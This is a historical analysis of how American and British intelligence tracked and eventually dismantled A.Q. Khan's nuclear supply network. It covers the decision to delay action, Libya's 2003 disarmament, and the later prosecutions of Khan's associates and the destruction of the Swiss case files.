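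From September 2000 the analysts were up to date. They described mass production in the month the samples arrived, and the Malaysian factory within months of the contract. They had been slower to learn of the earlier P-1s, and may have taken longer still to learn of the warhead papers. In the summer of 2002 the British government feared that Khan might help his customers build warheads. Libya already had the design by then. *Case Study*, written by an American commission, says that American agencies learned of the design through their work against the network, but it gives no date. John Wolf, then an assistant secretary of state, was unsure whether the American or British government knew of the design before Libya decided to give up its programme.

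Senior British officials took the news seriously. Sir William Ehrman, a Foreign Office director at the time, told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, that Iran, North Korea and Libya were "probably of greater concern than Iraq" for nuclear and missile proliferation. Lord Wilson, Cabinet Secretary until September 2002, called Khan's activities "truly chilling".

The Butler Report is less useful on Khan's other customers. The committee acknowledged that it chose cases in which intelligence had helped to expose a programme, so successes were likely to predominate. The report's chapter on Iran mostly lists what Iran had announced or the IAEA had found by 2004, and its chapter on North Korea is mainly about missiles. It gives no dated JIC judgement that Khan had sold centrifuges to either country.

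### Counting the delays

For Iran and North Korea, the date of a firm judgement has to be inferred from events. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors first entered it in February 2003. They saw a cascade in one hall and a much larger hall nearby with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Heinonen asked his escort how Iran had managed it and was told, "With information off the Internet." He did not believe it, and a British inspector later recognised the Urenco design. By late 2002 the Americans were sure enough about North Korea to confront Pyongyang, which at first admitted having a secret enrichment programme.

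The last column of the table shows the time up to the BBC China seizure in October 2003 for Libya, and up to Khan's confession in February 2004 for the others.

| Customer | First clue | Firm judgement | Clue to judgement | Judgement to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1989 | February 2003 | About 14 years | 1 year |
| North Korea | Late 1998 | Late 2002 | About 4 years | A little over 1 year |
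| Libya | 1999 | July 2002 | About 3 years | 15 months |

Each clue came within about two years of the customer's first centrifuges or, in Iran's case, its first drawings and parts. Libya had also bought drawings in 1991, apparently unnoticed. Most of the delay came afterwards, when the services had a correct report but did not yet trust it or had stopped thinking about it.

The figures for Libya depend on which assessment counts as firm. The analysts already thought in April 2000 that the customer was Libya, and the American commission also dates the information that the network's centrifuge shipments were going there to 2000. Counting from then, the analysts took about a year to reach their judgement, and action came three and a half years later. July 2002 is the safer date for certainty, but the two governments knew enough in 2000 that the delay after that was largely a choice, since they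 put off acting in order to learn more.

The response to the North Korean dealings could also be judged more favorably, since Talbott protested within weeks of the first evidence, and in 2000 a foreign tip-off led Pakistani officers to search a C-130 bound for Pyongyang. Neither step is known to have stopped a shipment.

### Why nobody expected an exporter

James Lawler, the CIA officer who led the operation against the network, said of this failure, "We were very slow," in a November 2025 interview with the Indian news agency ANI, reported in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*. He and his colleagues took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but never imagined that he would become a supplier himself. Lawler has an interest in making the CIA look good, which makes his admission more believable.

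Einhorn said much the same of Khan's travels, that "we thought it was probably related to imports rather than exports". The assumption was reasonable because Khan was importing, and he used the same traders to buy and to sell. An analyst who expected a buyer would have found plenty of evidence of one. Corera adds that Western officials doubted that developing countries could master enrichment. Anyone who doubted Pakistan's ability to do so would have been unlikely to look for Pakistani exports.

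After 1991, British and American eavesdroppers gave priority to nuclear leaks from the former Soviet Union, according to SPYSCAPE's *Special Relationships, Part 3*, a podcast featuring Lawler and the intelligence historian Michael Smith. The danger was real, and Russia did help Iran's nuclear programme, so Einhorn's belief that Iran had turned to Moscow was partly right.

KRL itself was hard to penetrate. American intelligence officers classed Pakistan as a "hard target", and the Pakistani authorities knew the Americans were interested and protected the laboratory and its scientists. While Khan was selling from KRL's own stores, outsiders could see little more than the movements of people and aircraft.

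Few people saw the clues that did get out. The State Department's chronology was highly classified, and the agencies guarded their sources closely. A former intelligence officer told the Los Angeles Times that acting on an intercept could have exposed a collection system worth millions of dollars, or one crucial source. People who might have connected an Iranian report from 1989 with an Iraqi memo found in 1995 were thus less likely to see both. The British later deliberately avoided this problem. The Committee of Privy Counsellors put most weight on an early decision in the operation to share all information at working level, however sensitive.

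### Getting inside

Once Khan moved production abroad for Libya, his associates had to phone and email one another across several countries. Smith says that GCHQ, the British eavesdropping agency, used these calls and emails to work out who belonged to the network and who might be worth recruiting. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later boasted that "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms."

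Lawler dates the start of the operation to late 1997 or early 1998. He reasoned that he would have to become a proliferator to defeat proliferators. The CIA set up companies overseas that seemed to deal in goods for weapons programmes, and he says that members of Khan's network approached them within a few months. The companies then supplied equipment that CIA officers had sabotaged. At most ten people at headquarters worked on the operation full time, and officers abroad supported them.

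His account needs some caution. According to the Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas, he was chief of the CIA's "takedown team" for Khan and won an agency award, so he is describing his own success. Much of the operation remains secret, and few outsiders can check what he says. He also gets some facts wrong. He told the podcast that India first tested a nuclear device in 1970 or 1971, but the test was in 1974. He told ANI that the BBC China carried "hundreds of thousands of nuclear components", but the Malaysian police counted 25,442 Malaysian-made parts, and the searchers missed the Turkish consignment.

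The outline is more reliable, because Corera, writing nearly twenty years earlier, also put the penetration in the late 1990s. The two speakers on the podcast disagree about who deserves credit. Lawler says his team discovered the network, while Smith says signals intelligence revealed what Khan was doing. Both may be right about different parts of the story, since intercepts can identify a trader and a front company can then do business with him.

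### The Tinners

The best-known agents were the Tinners, the Swiss family who had parts made for Khan and supervised work at SCOPE. SpaceWar's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that the CIA recruited Urs Tinner in 2000 and that he later brought in his father and brother. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT* adds that the agency paid the family $10 million over four years, some of it in cash in a suitcase. The sources were unnamed officials. However, Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008) reports that, according to former Bush administration officials, Washington urged the Swiss to destroy files on the case partly to hide the relationship, which supports the claim that it existed.

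Inside Story dates the recruitment of Urs and Marco to 2003, but 2000 fits better. Four years of payments from 2003 would have run until 2007, long after the network collapsed, and Urs was in custody for almost five years until December 2008. Recruitment in 2000 would also help explain how British analysts knew of the Malaysian production by March 2002, if the CIA shared what a recruit told it.

In 2003 and 2004 IAEA inspectors in Iran and Libya found vacuum pumps that looked perfect but did not work. They traced the pumps from a German manufacturer to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The New York Times linked this sabotage to the Tinners, and Urs Tinner said on Swiss television that he had tampered with centrifuges. The pumps in Iran are puzzling because the last known contact between Iran and the network was in 1999. Either supplies continued after that, or the pumps reached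 Iran by another route, perhaps through one of the CIA's companies. It is unknown how much the sabotage delayed either programme, though Libya's was failing without it.

Inside Story mentions a suspicion that the Tinners were working for both sides. It is hard to dismiss, since they kept supplying the network while the CIA paid them. But an informer in a smuggling ring has to do some smuggling to keep his place, so this conduct alone cannot show whether they were loyal to the CIA.

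### Who gave away the ship

According to Dawn, Urs Tinner claimed on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the BBC China's cargo, and a CIA spokesman would not discuss the claim. Smith instead credits an MI6 agent inside the network. The Los Angeles Times reported that British intelligence learned in August 2003 that a shipment was about to leave the Malaysian factory, and that American satellites then tracked it.

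The men who carried out the search at Taranto took off the Malaysian crates and left the Turkish ones, as one would expect if the tip came from someone at SCOPE. An agent in Dubai, where the network brought its goods together, would have been more likely to know about both. This is some evidence that Tinner was the source, though it doesn't rule out a second source who confirmed his report.

The seizure gave the two governments evidence they could show, and they had more. Smith says that Steve Kappes, a senior CIA officer, confronted Libya's intelligence chief, Moussa Koussa, at an English country hotel that autumn with details of Libya's purchases, including a recording of Khan talking in Casablanca to the head of the Libyan programme. Smith was not present, but Bush has said publicly that American and British officers recorded the network's conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times,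 Khan negotiated the Libyan deal partly in Casablanca in 1997. If the CIA made its recording then, it knew about Libya at least two years earlier than the American commission suggests, but the recording more likely comes from a later meeting in the city.

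## The decision to keep watching rather than act

By April 2000 British analysts thought that Khan's associates were supplying Libya, but the American and British governments did not try to close the network down until the autumn of 2003. Between those dates, Libya received its sample P-2 centrifuges, the uranium gas and the warhead papers.

Einhorn, who was at the State Department until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times, "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time." Officials debated whether to stop it at once or keep watching until they could eliminate it completely, and those who wanted to wait won. Other officials told the newspaper that the intelligence of 2000 and 2001 was too limited to act on. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Einhorn's "as we knew it" limits his claim to the part of the network that the intelligence services had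 found.

### The argument for waiting

Those who wanted to wait relied on four premises:

1. Early action removes only the members whom the services can already see.
2. The others regroup and go back into business.
3. Further watching reveals those others.
4. Close watching limits the harm that the network does in the meantime.

If all this is true, governments should wait until they have identified almost everyone in the network and then strike at them all at once. But if smugglers didn't regroup, an early strike would carry little risk. And if watching did nothing to limit sales, the network could do more damage during the wait than the final strike would prevent.

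George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, defended the wait in his memoir. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) quotes his argument that an officer's instinct is to act on the first shred of intelligence about nuclear proliferation. Tenet wrote that the officer has to control that instinct if he hopes to "remove the network both root and branch", because if he pulls off only the top, the rest will grow again. William Tobey, who served on President Bush's National Security Council staff, adds that the CIA tried to limit the risk by watching Khan "so closely that he could pose little danger".

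The Committee of Privy Counsellors similarly explained that the government had deferred action so that the agencies could learn the full extent of the network and understand the nuclear programmes of Khan's other customers. By January 2003 Khan's business had reached the point where it would be dangerous to let it continue. The committee called the outcome "a remarkable tribute to the work of the intelligence agencies", though it acknowledged an element of luck. John Wolf, the American assistant secretary of state, considered the affair "a textbook case of government doing things right".

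### What watching gained and what it missed

If the services had acted in April 2000, when they were still piecing the network together, they would certainly have missed people, but there would also have been fewer people to catch. Tahir did not sign his contract with the Malaysian factory until December 2001. Some of what the services learned by waiting concerned workshops that earlier action might have prevented.

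Early in 2005, a year after Khan's confession, investigators told the Los Angeles Times that parts of the network seemed to be at work again, this time buying for Pakistan, and that a shipment of high-strength aluminium for centrifuges had just been stopped. Corera said in 2006 that some of the European businessmen were still not entirely out of business. Three and a half years of watching did not remove the whole network. It did end the exports, as far as anyone knows, and Daniel Salisbury wrote in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) that he had seen no network quite like it since. But the exports may have ended mainly because Khan was under house arrest, and the services had known about him from the start.

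By early 2003 British intelligence had identified more of the suppliers, the banks that handled the money and the companies that shipped the goods, and the British and American governments later used what they knew to corner Libya. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment was therefore too harsh when he told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't see what was gained by waiting". He is more convincing when he says that nobody knows what North Korea got. The services also overheard Khan's associates talking about another customer, whom they never identified.

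Watching also became less useful over time. From the summer of 2002, members of the network systematically shredded papers and deleted emails because they had realised that someone was watching them. The services kept watching for another fifteen months, while evidence that later investigators would need disappeared. Corera says that in the same year members began burning the centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai, so there were more copies of the most dangerous files and fewer records of who had received them.

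Acting against a network can also reveal how it works. The Committee of Privy Counsellors observed that successful seizures often produce new leads, from documents and from questioning the people involved. Much of what the public knows about the Tinners, Lerch and the South African workshops comes from Tahir's statements to the Malaysian police, who began investigating only after the seizure of the BBC China's cargo. Acting against the network in 2001 would also have produced witnesses, though perhaps not such well-placed ones.

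Intelligence agencies have a professional reason to keep watching rather than act, because they can always find something more to learn. Some officials complained to the Los Angeles Times that the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, were addicted to gathering information. Richard Falkenrath, then on the National Security Council staff, remembered a suspicion that the agencies were "all about reporting and watching". Few people could object, because Tenet often briefed only the president on the operation against Khan.

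Some evidence supports the claim that close watching limited the harm. British customs officers and several European governments intercepted other goods on their way to Libya. The sabotaged equipment probably helped too. According to the Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes*, court records from the Tinner case made clear that the CIA had recruited insiders to give Iran faulty goods, so unnamed officials are no longer the only source for the sabotage. But the Malaysian parts seized in October 2003 came from the factory's fourth shipment, and the first three had left the factory unhindered.

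The warhead papers are a much worse failure. They reached Libya in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the two governments had identified Khan's ring and suspected Libya of being a customer. It is unclear whether either government had learned of them before Libya gave up its programme. If neither had, the services weren't watching closely enough to limit the harm. If one had, it let Gaddafi get a bomb design that two specialists who examined it considered an excellent starting point for building a warhead. Sabotage, which can make a pump fail, could not help with this either, at least once genuine drawings had changed hands, because copies of the drawings would be just as useful.

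Perkovich also complained that Iran had obtained centrifuge equipment and possibly a weapon design. That is a fair criticism of American policy over the whole period, but a weaker one of the decision to wait after 2000, because Iran's large delivery came in the mid-1990s and its last known contact with the network was in 1999. The known damage from waiting after 2000 was mostly in Libya, which later handed over its purchases, though nobody in 2001 could have counted on that.

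### When waiting stops paying

The dispute is partly about quantities that nobody measured. The following rule is only an illustration, and there is no sign that any official used it. A government should wait another month only if

*g* × *S* > *m*

where *g* is the amount by which a month of watching raises the chance of ending the network for good, *S* is the harm that the network would do if it survived, and *m* is the harm to expect from that month's sales.

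Suppose the network's survival would do 100 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale, and a strike today has a 50 per cent chance of ending the network. Another month of watching raises that chance to 52 per cent, which reduces the expected harm by 0.02 × 100, or 2. If ordinary sales of parts do 1 unit of harm a month, waiting reduces the expected harm by 1 overall, so the government should wait.

Watching can't have kept adding two percentage points a month to the chance of success, because the chance would have reached 100 per cent after 25 months, and the services waited 42, from April 2000 to October 2003. The monthly gain must have been smaller from the start or have shrunk along the way. Once a month of watching adds only half a point, it is worth 0.5, which is less than the harm from even the ordinary sales.

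Suppose a sale that nobody can undo, such as a warhead design, does 40 units of harm. After 18 months of waiting, the government in the example is 18 units ahead, and one such sale would leave it 22 units behind. The government doesn't know in advance whether the sale will happen, so it has to include the risk in *m*. A 5 per cent chance in a given month adds 0.05 × 40, or 2, to the expected harm.

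| Situation | Value of another month's watching | Expected harm that month | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much to learn, ordinary sales only | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| Little left to learn, ordinary sales only | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| Much to learn, 5 per cent chance of an irreversible sale | 2 | 3 | Act |

On these numbers, waiting is no longer justified once the chance of an irreversible sale exceeds 2.5 per cent a month. A lower risk can still be serious over a long wait. At 2 per cent a month, waiting is justified each month, but the chance of at least one irreversible sale over 42 months is about 57 per cent. A government that decides one month at a time can easily overlook the total risk it has accepted.

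The rule's answer depends on the numbers used, but it helps to date the mistake. Waiting was defensible in April 2000 because the services still had much to learn. Even then the risk of an irreversible sale was not negligible, since the memo that UN inspectors found in 1995 recorded an offer of bomb designs to Iraq. By the summer of 2002 the British government feared that Khan would help his customers build warheads, and the network was destroying its records. The expected harm from each month of waiting had risen, and watching had become less valuable. Waiting another fifteen months is hard to justify on Tenet's grounds alone.

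The rule assumes that a government knows how to act. Corera is more sympathetic to the officials here, remarking that "knowing something is not the same as knowing how to stop it". The officials considered covertly blowing up some of the Malaysian plants but rejected the idea. They also doubted that they could stop every businessman in every country, or persuade other governments that the intelligence was sound this time. Those difficulties make an early strike less likely to succeed, but they favour waiting only if time would reduce them.

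### What Pakistan was worth to Washington

American officials also left Khan alone because they needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, first in the 1980s and again after September 2001. Unlike the wish to catch more of his associates, the need for Pakistan's help gave them a reason to keep waiting even after they knew enough to act, for as long as that need lasted.

President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, after it emerged that Khan was using plans stolen from Urenco. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. During the 1980s the Reagan and first Bush administrations gave Pakistan $600 million a year in military and economic assistance. The law required the administration to certify every year that Pakistan had no bomb. Corera says it kept doing so when the opposite was pretty obvious,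 and that many people who were in Congress at the time feel officials lied to them. The first President Bush reimposed sanctions in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

During the Afghan war, Washington was mostly tolerating Khan's imports. The first known report to the CIA that he was supplying Iran dates from 1989, so the Reagan administration probably didn't knowingly accept his exports to keep Pakistan's help in the war. Corera argues that the administration could still have prevented the exports by breaking up the buying network before it turned to selling. He is probably right that this was the easiest opportunity anyone had, because the same traders handled both the buying and the selling.

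The CIA's Lawler gives a milder explanation. In the ANI interview reported by The Statesman, he said the agency had limited resources and too many Cold War crises, and he denied that Saudi pressure played any part. Limited resources could explain why the CIA missed things, but not why an administration would certify something that its own intelligence contradicted.

In April 2000 the alliance mattered much less. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan eleven years earlier, and Washington had been punishing Pakistan over its bomb. The wish to learn more therefore better explains the first year or so of waiting. Politics still played some part. Falkenrath remembers officials asking early in 2001, "What would we do about Khan, what would Pakistan tolerate?"

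After the attacks of September 2001, American officials were reluctant to risk losing Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. This gave anyone who wanted to wait a second reason to do so, and it is impossible to tell from the delay alone which reason mattered more. Preparing for war in Iraq also took up much of the officials' attention in 2002. But Pakistan was still an essential ally when Bush and Tenet finally confronted Musharraf in September 2003, so the alliance had not made action impossible.

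The alliance probably had more influence on how gently Washington treated Pakistan afterwards. The Americans let Musharraf deal with Khan, accepted the pardon and did not get to question Khan directly. In testimony that the CIA (2004) published weeks after the confession, Tenet called Musharraf "a courageous and indispensable ally". Congress approved $3 billion in aid over five years. If Washington was willing to settle for house arrest, it might have proposed that in early 2001, when Musharraf was already removing Khan from KRL. It would have had less evidence to show Musharraf, but he would have been easier to persuade.

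### The autumn of 2003

Libya began the events that ended the wait. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam contacted British intelligence and offered to talk about his country's weapons. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, agreed to test the offer secretly through their intelligence services. The CIA's Steve Kappes and a British colleague met Moussa Koussa, Libya's intelligence chief, several times between April and August. The Libyans asked for a sign of good faith first, but Kappes refused to offer anything until Libya gave up its programmes and let outsiders verify that it had done so.

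In early September Gaddafi received Kappes in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. According to Tobey, Gaddafi ranted for almost fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said that he wanted to "clean the file". Someone had warned Kappes on the way to expect a rough quarter of an hour, and he took the rant for a rehearsed performance. Gaddafi became angry again when inspections were mentioned, but said he might accept "visits" by technical experts.

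The intelligence services knew that a shipment from the Malaysian factory was heading for Libya. Seizing it would warn Khan, so Bush and Tenet went to Musharraf first. On 24 September, at the Waldorf Astoria in New York, Bush asked Musharraf to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet told Musharraf that Khan was betraying his country and had sold its secrets to the highest bidders. "We know this because we stole them from him," he said. Tenet produced blueprints and drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Tobey thinks treason was a more powerful charge than proliferation in Pakistan, where Khan was a hero.

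Musharraf later described the meeting as one of his most embarrassing moments as president. Tobey, who relied largely on Tenet's memoir, reports that Musharraf answered only, "Thank you George, I will take care of this." Lawler remembers hearing a much angrier reply, in which Musharraf swore and said he would kill Khan. Tenet was in the room, so his version is safer to rely on. Either way, Musharraf was slow to act. Richard Armitage, the American deputy secretary of state, brought him more evidence on 6 October, and Corera reports that the Americans were still pressing him in late January, when Colin Powell, the secretary of state, telephoned him.

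The BBC China docked at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 3 October according to Tobey, or 4 October according to RUSI. The German and Italian governments had agreed to the diversion. The captain received the numbers of five containers to unload, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse nearby. Officials later argued over whether the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new agreement among governments to stop such cargoes, deserved the credit. Tenet thought the initiative had played almost no part.

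The two governments now had proof they could show people without exposing their informers. On 7 October a British officer told the Libyans about the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They also agreed to let in a team of American and British experts, which they had resisted until then.

The team spent 19 to 29 October in Libya and learned much less than it wanted. Some of the Libyans seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. They made a few grudging concessions after the experts packed their bags and threatened to leave. In late November Kappes and his colleague confronted the Libyans with more evidence. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and showed the visitors the warhead papers. The CIA believed that Khan had charged them $100 million,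 but according to Tenet's memoir, as RUSI retells it, they answered, "We thought the price was $200 million!" If they meant it, either the usual estimate of the price is too low or someone kept the difference.

On 16 December the two sides met in London to agree on a public statement. The Libyan draft mentioned no banned weapons. After six hours the Libyans accepted specific wording on each type. Blair telephoned Gaddafi two days later, and Libya's foreign minister announced the decision on 19 December. Foreign teams removed about 500 tons of equipment in early 2004, including 38 tons of maraging steel. In *One Year Later in Libya*, Cirincione and Prasad (2004) count ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites that Libya opened to inspectors. Libya was less honest about chemical weapons. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the interim government found several hundred hidden munitions filled with mustard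 agent.

### Why Libya gave up

American officials involved in the seizure said it was what finally persuaded Gaddafi. It helps explain how much Libya disclosed, but not why Libya made contact, because Saif al-Islam had done that about seven months earlier. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how Washington and London coerced Gaddafi, finds that at each stage the Libyans admitted only what they had learned the other side already knew. Until the seizure in October, they could hope to settle matters without mentioning their centrifuges.

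The Bush administration preferred to credit the Iraq war. Vice-President Dick Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came five days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. But the Libyans had admitted to their nuclear programme and shown the warhead papers by 12 December, the day before the capture. Robert Joseph, who led the American side in London, sensed that the capture weighed heavily on the Libyans there. The chapter draws on the record of the secret talks to argue that the capture actually made Gaddafi hesitate, and that he went ahead only after another telephone call.

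The invasion probably mattered more than the capture. Libya made its approach just before the war started, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kappes thought that the quick defeat of the Taliban in 2001 had also impressed the Libyans. But fear alone had not worked before. Libya continued its nuclear programme after American bombs hit one of Gaddafi's homes in 1986. It also did not cancel its orders after Baghdad fell in April 2003, and the Malaysian factory was still sending parts in August.

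Sanctions best explain why Gaddafi wanted a settlement at all, though they worked slowly. Jentleson and Whytock show in *Who "Won" Libya* that American sanctions did little in the 1980s because other countries bought the oil, with Italy raising its share of Libya's oil exports from 19 per cent in 1980 to 33 per cent in 1987. UN sanctions followed in 1992, but Libya still revived its centrifuge project in 1995. By the late 1990s, however, Gaddafi needed Western investment, above all American, and had begun to repair relations with the West over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Takeyh, a specialist on the region, therefore regards the case as a victory for containment, sanctions and diplomacy. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought that Gaddafi may have hoped for some years to regain Western favour while keeping his weapons programmes, and that the Iraq war hastened a change already under way.

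The best account seems to be that sanctions and a decaying economy made Gaddafi want a deal, the war probably made him seek one in March 2003, and the seizure made it much harder for him to leave the centrifuges out of it. None of these would have been enough if he had expected the Americans to overthrow him anyway. The chapter gives most weight to this point, arguing that he had defied credible threats since 1986 and gave way only when he believed Washington would leave him alone if he disarmed.

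He may also have been giving up less than he claimed. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, describes the programme as failing. According to the chapter, however, Libya's leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a weapon. Both can be right, since the leaders may have overestimated what their technicians could do.

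The outcome in Libya supports the decision to wait less than Tenet's defenders suppose. Corera says that the debate over how to stop Khan was stuck until Gaddafi's change of mind gave the two governments a "lucky break". They had not planned on this when they chose to wait in 2000, and Gaddafi's change of mind owed a good deal to sanctions and a war that had nothing to do with Khan. The years of watching did let them catch the Libyans out when the chance came, but they did so largely by seizing one ship, and parts had been leaving the Malaysian factory since December 2002.

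Gaddafi stayed in power for eight more years, until a civil war and foreign intervention brought him down in 2011. Khan's other customers took his fall as a warning against giving up their nuclear programs. Ali Khamenei, as Iran's supreme leader, said his country would not follow Libya's path, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. In 2016 North Korea's state news agency blamed the destruction of Saddam's and Gaddafi's governments on their "giving up nuclear programs of their own accord".

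## Punishments and new controls after 2004

Libya's disclosures left several governments with suspects to deal with. Pakistan dealt fastest with the most important one, Khan. Musharraf pardoned him the day after Khan's television broadcast, although nobody had charged him. Other countries took up to eight years to finish dealing with his associates, few of whom spent long in prison.

### Khan at home

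Breivik and Toft describe the pardon as conditional. Khan had to stay in his house in Islamabad under guard, but he kept the wealth investigators had traced. Pakistani officials questioned between 11 and 25 people from KRL and held most of them for a few weeks, but prosecutors charged none of them. The government also banned scientists in the weapons programme from leaving the country. It said it wanted them available for questioning, though the ban also kept them away from foreign investigators.

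Pakistan never let a foreign investigator question Khan in person. The IAEA could send written questions to the Pakistani authorities, who sent back what they said were his answers. Some questions reportedly went unanswered, and the inspectors could not tell whether the answers they did receive were complete. Pakistani officials argued that Khan knew too much about the country's own weapons to talk to foreigners. He did know a lot about them, and he also knew which foreign companies had helped Pakistan get round export controls. But questions about what Tahir had shipped to Tripoli would have put few Pakistani secrets at risk, and Pakistani officers could have sat in on the interviews. Pressure from China may have been another reason. Mishra writes that Chinese officials urged Musharraf to end the controversy because they feared that Khan would describe his dealings with them.

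On 2 May 2006 Pakistan's Foreign Office announced that "this chapter" was closed. Investigators had not identified the network's fourth customer by then, and Khan, the person most likely to have known, has since died.

A new government relaxed the house arrest in 2008, and in February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared Khan a free man. Under a confidential agreement with the government, guards still accompanied him and he could not travel freely. A few weeks earlier, the US State Department had imposed sanctions on Khan, twelve other people and three companies. The list, which Dawn published, includes Tahir, Lerch and Peter Griffin. It also includes Shah Hakim Zain, chief executive of the Malaysian group that owned SCOPE, so Washington evidently did not accept the Malaysian police's finding that SCOPE had been an innocent supplier. The three Tinners, who had worked for the CIA, are not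 on the list.

### The associates

By early 2007, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people, by Breivik and Toft's count. Albright and Rietz, who attended the Tinners' trial, write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the network had more than 50 key people. The table shows what happened to the main figures in the Libyan deal.

| Person | Outcome | Time in custody |
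|---|---|---|
| Khan | Pardoned, 2004 | Five years' house arrest |
| Tahir | Never charged | About four years in Malaysia |
| Urs Tinner | 50 months, 2012 | 50 months, before trial |
| Marco Tinner | 41 months, 2012 | 41 months, before trial |
| Friedrich Tinner | Two years, suspended, 2012 | Five months, before trial |
| Gotthard Lerch | Five and a half years, 2008 | Two years |
| Gerhard Wisser | 18 years, conditional | Mostly house arrest |
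| Daniel Geiges | 13 years, suspended, 2008 | Brief, if any |
| Johan Meyer | Charges dropped | Six days |

The Swiss sentences come from Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*. Albright and Rietz give Marco Tinner's sentence as 2.4 years, which is probably a mistake, since 41 months is 3.4 years.

The South African punishments were lighter in practice than the formal sentences. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* gives Wisser's sentence as 18 years in prison, but Albright and Rietz write that he and Geiges served five conditional years, mostly at home. Geiges was 69 and seriously ill with cancer when he made his plea bargain, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. Meyer had led the police to Wisser, and prosecutors dropped charges that could have sent Meyer to prison for up to 15 years.

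Malaysia held Tahir under an internal security law that allowed detention without trial. British and Emirati investigators ended their inquiries into Griffin and his son Paul without prosecuting either. Nobody prosecuted SCOPE's directors, and in 2012 Albright and Rietz expected no trials in Turkey.

Courts dealt more harshly with some of the men who had supplied Pakistan itself. In 2005 a German court sentenced Rainer Vollmerich to a little over seven years for falsifying documents to send nuclear goods to Pakistan through South Africa. Breivik and Toft wrote in 2007 that this was the longest sentence so far in connection with the network. Another German, Ernst Piffl, had received almost four years in 1998 for exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan. These prosecutions were probably easier because the goods had left from Germany and the paperwork was there. A Dutch court was more lenient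 with Henk Slebos, whose firms had sent Pakistan about one shipment a week through the 1990s, often after officials had warned him not to. In December 2005 he received four months and a large fine.

### Why the sentences were light

Most of the laws punished the export of listed goods without a licence, a modest offence. For a heavier charge, prosecutors had to show that the exporter knew he was helping to build a bomb. The network's cover stories made this hard to prove, even against the people who had invented them. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* reports that in the 1980s a Dutch court found the intent for nuclear use unproven in an earlier case against Slebos.

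The prosecution of Lerch met most of these difficulties. Swiss police arrested him in 2004, and Switzerland extradited him to Germany. His first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, collapsed after the court found that the government had withheld documents. At the second, prosecutors could have used the War Weapons Control Act, which carries up to fifteen years. To do so, they needed proof that Lerch knew what his equipment was for. Two people who might have provided that proof, Tahir and Wisser, were in Malaysia and South Africa, and neither country had answered Germany's requests for legal help by 2007. Lerch eventually admitted that he had illegally exported vacuum technology between 1999 and 2003, and the court sentenced him to five and a half years. It noted the IAEA's statement that the piping system being built in South Africa was for Libya, but could not establish that Lerch had known this.

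Intelligence services held much of the evidence that could have filled these gaps, but it consisted of intercepted calls and informers' reports that no service wanted to see in open court. American officials were reluctant to share classified material even with the IAEA, because they thought some member states might use the agency to get nuclear secrets. So the governments that knew most about the network did little to help prosecutors convict its members. The problem was worse in Switzerland, where the informers were also the defendants.

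### The Swiss files

Swiss investigators had seized papers and computer files from the Tinners. Albright and Rietz put the total at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. Some of the material described how to build a nuclear weapon, which the Swiss justice minister learned from the American attorney general in July 2006. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, secretly ordered officials to destroy all of it.

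In the Swiss Parliament's *Affaire Tinner* (2009), an oversight committee rejected the government's explanation that it destroyed the files to keep the weapon designs from falling into the wrong hands. Ministers first considered this danger sixteen months after the justice ministry heard of the designs, and there was no serious security alert in that time. They could have tightened the guard on the papers or destroyed only the weapon designs. They ordered everything destroyed on the grounds that nobody had sorted the files in time, but this excuse is weak because IAEA experts marked the sensitive categories in December 2007 and officials did not destroy the files until February 2008.

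The United States had proposed that Switzerland instead hand the designs to a country entitled to have nuclear weapons, on terms that gave Swiss prosecutors access to them. Albright and Rietz say that the Swiss government was unwilling to pass its records to the Americans, but the committee found that ministers had never discussed the offer. The ministers did know that destroying the evidence would probably end the case. Claude Janiak, who led the committee, said the government had been wrong but had acted under pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Cabinet slammed in nuclear secrets case*. He didn't say who had applied it. The Bush administration had been vouching for the Tinners in private since 2004, and in 2007 the Federal Council also agreed not to prosecute CIA agents for what they had done in Switzerland.

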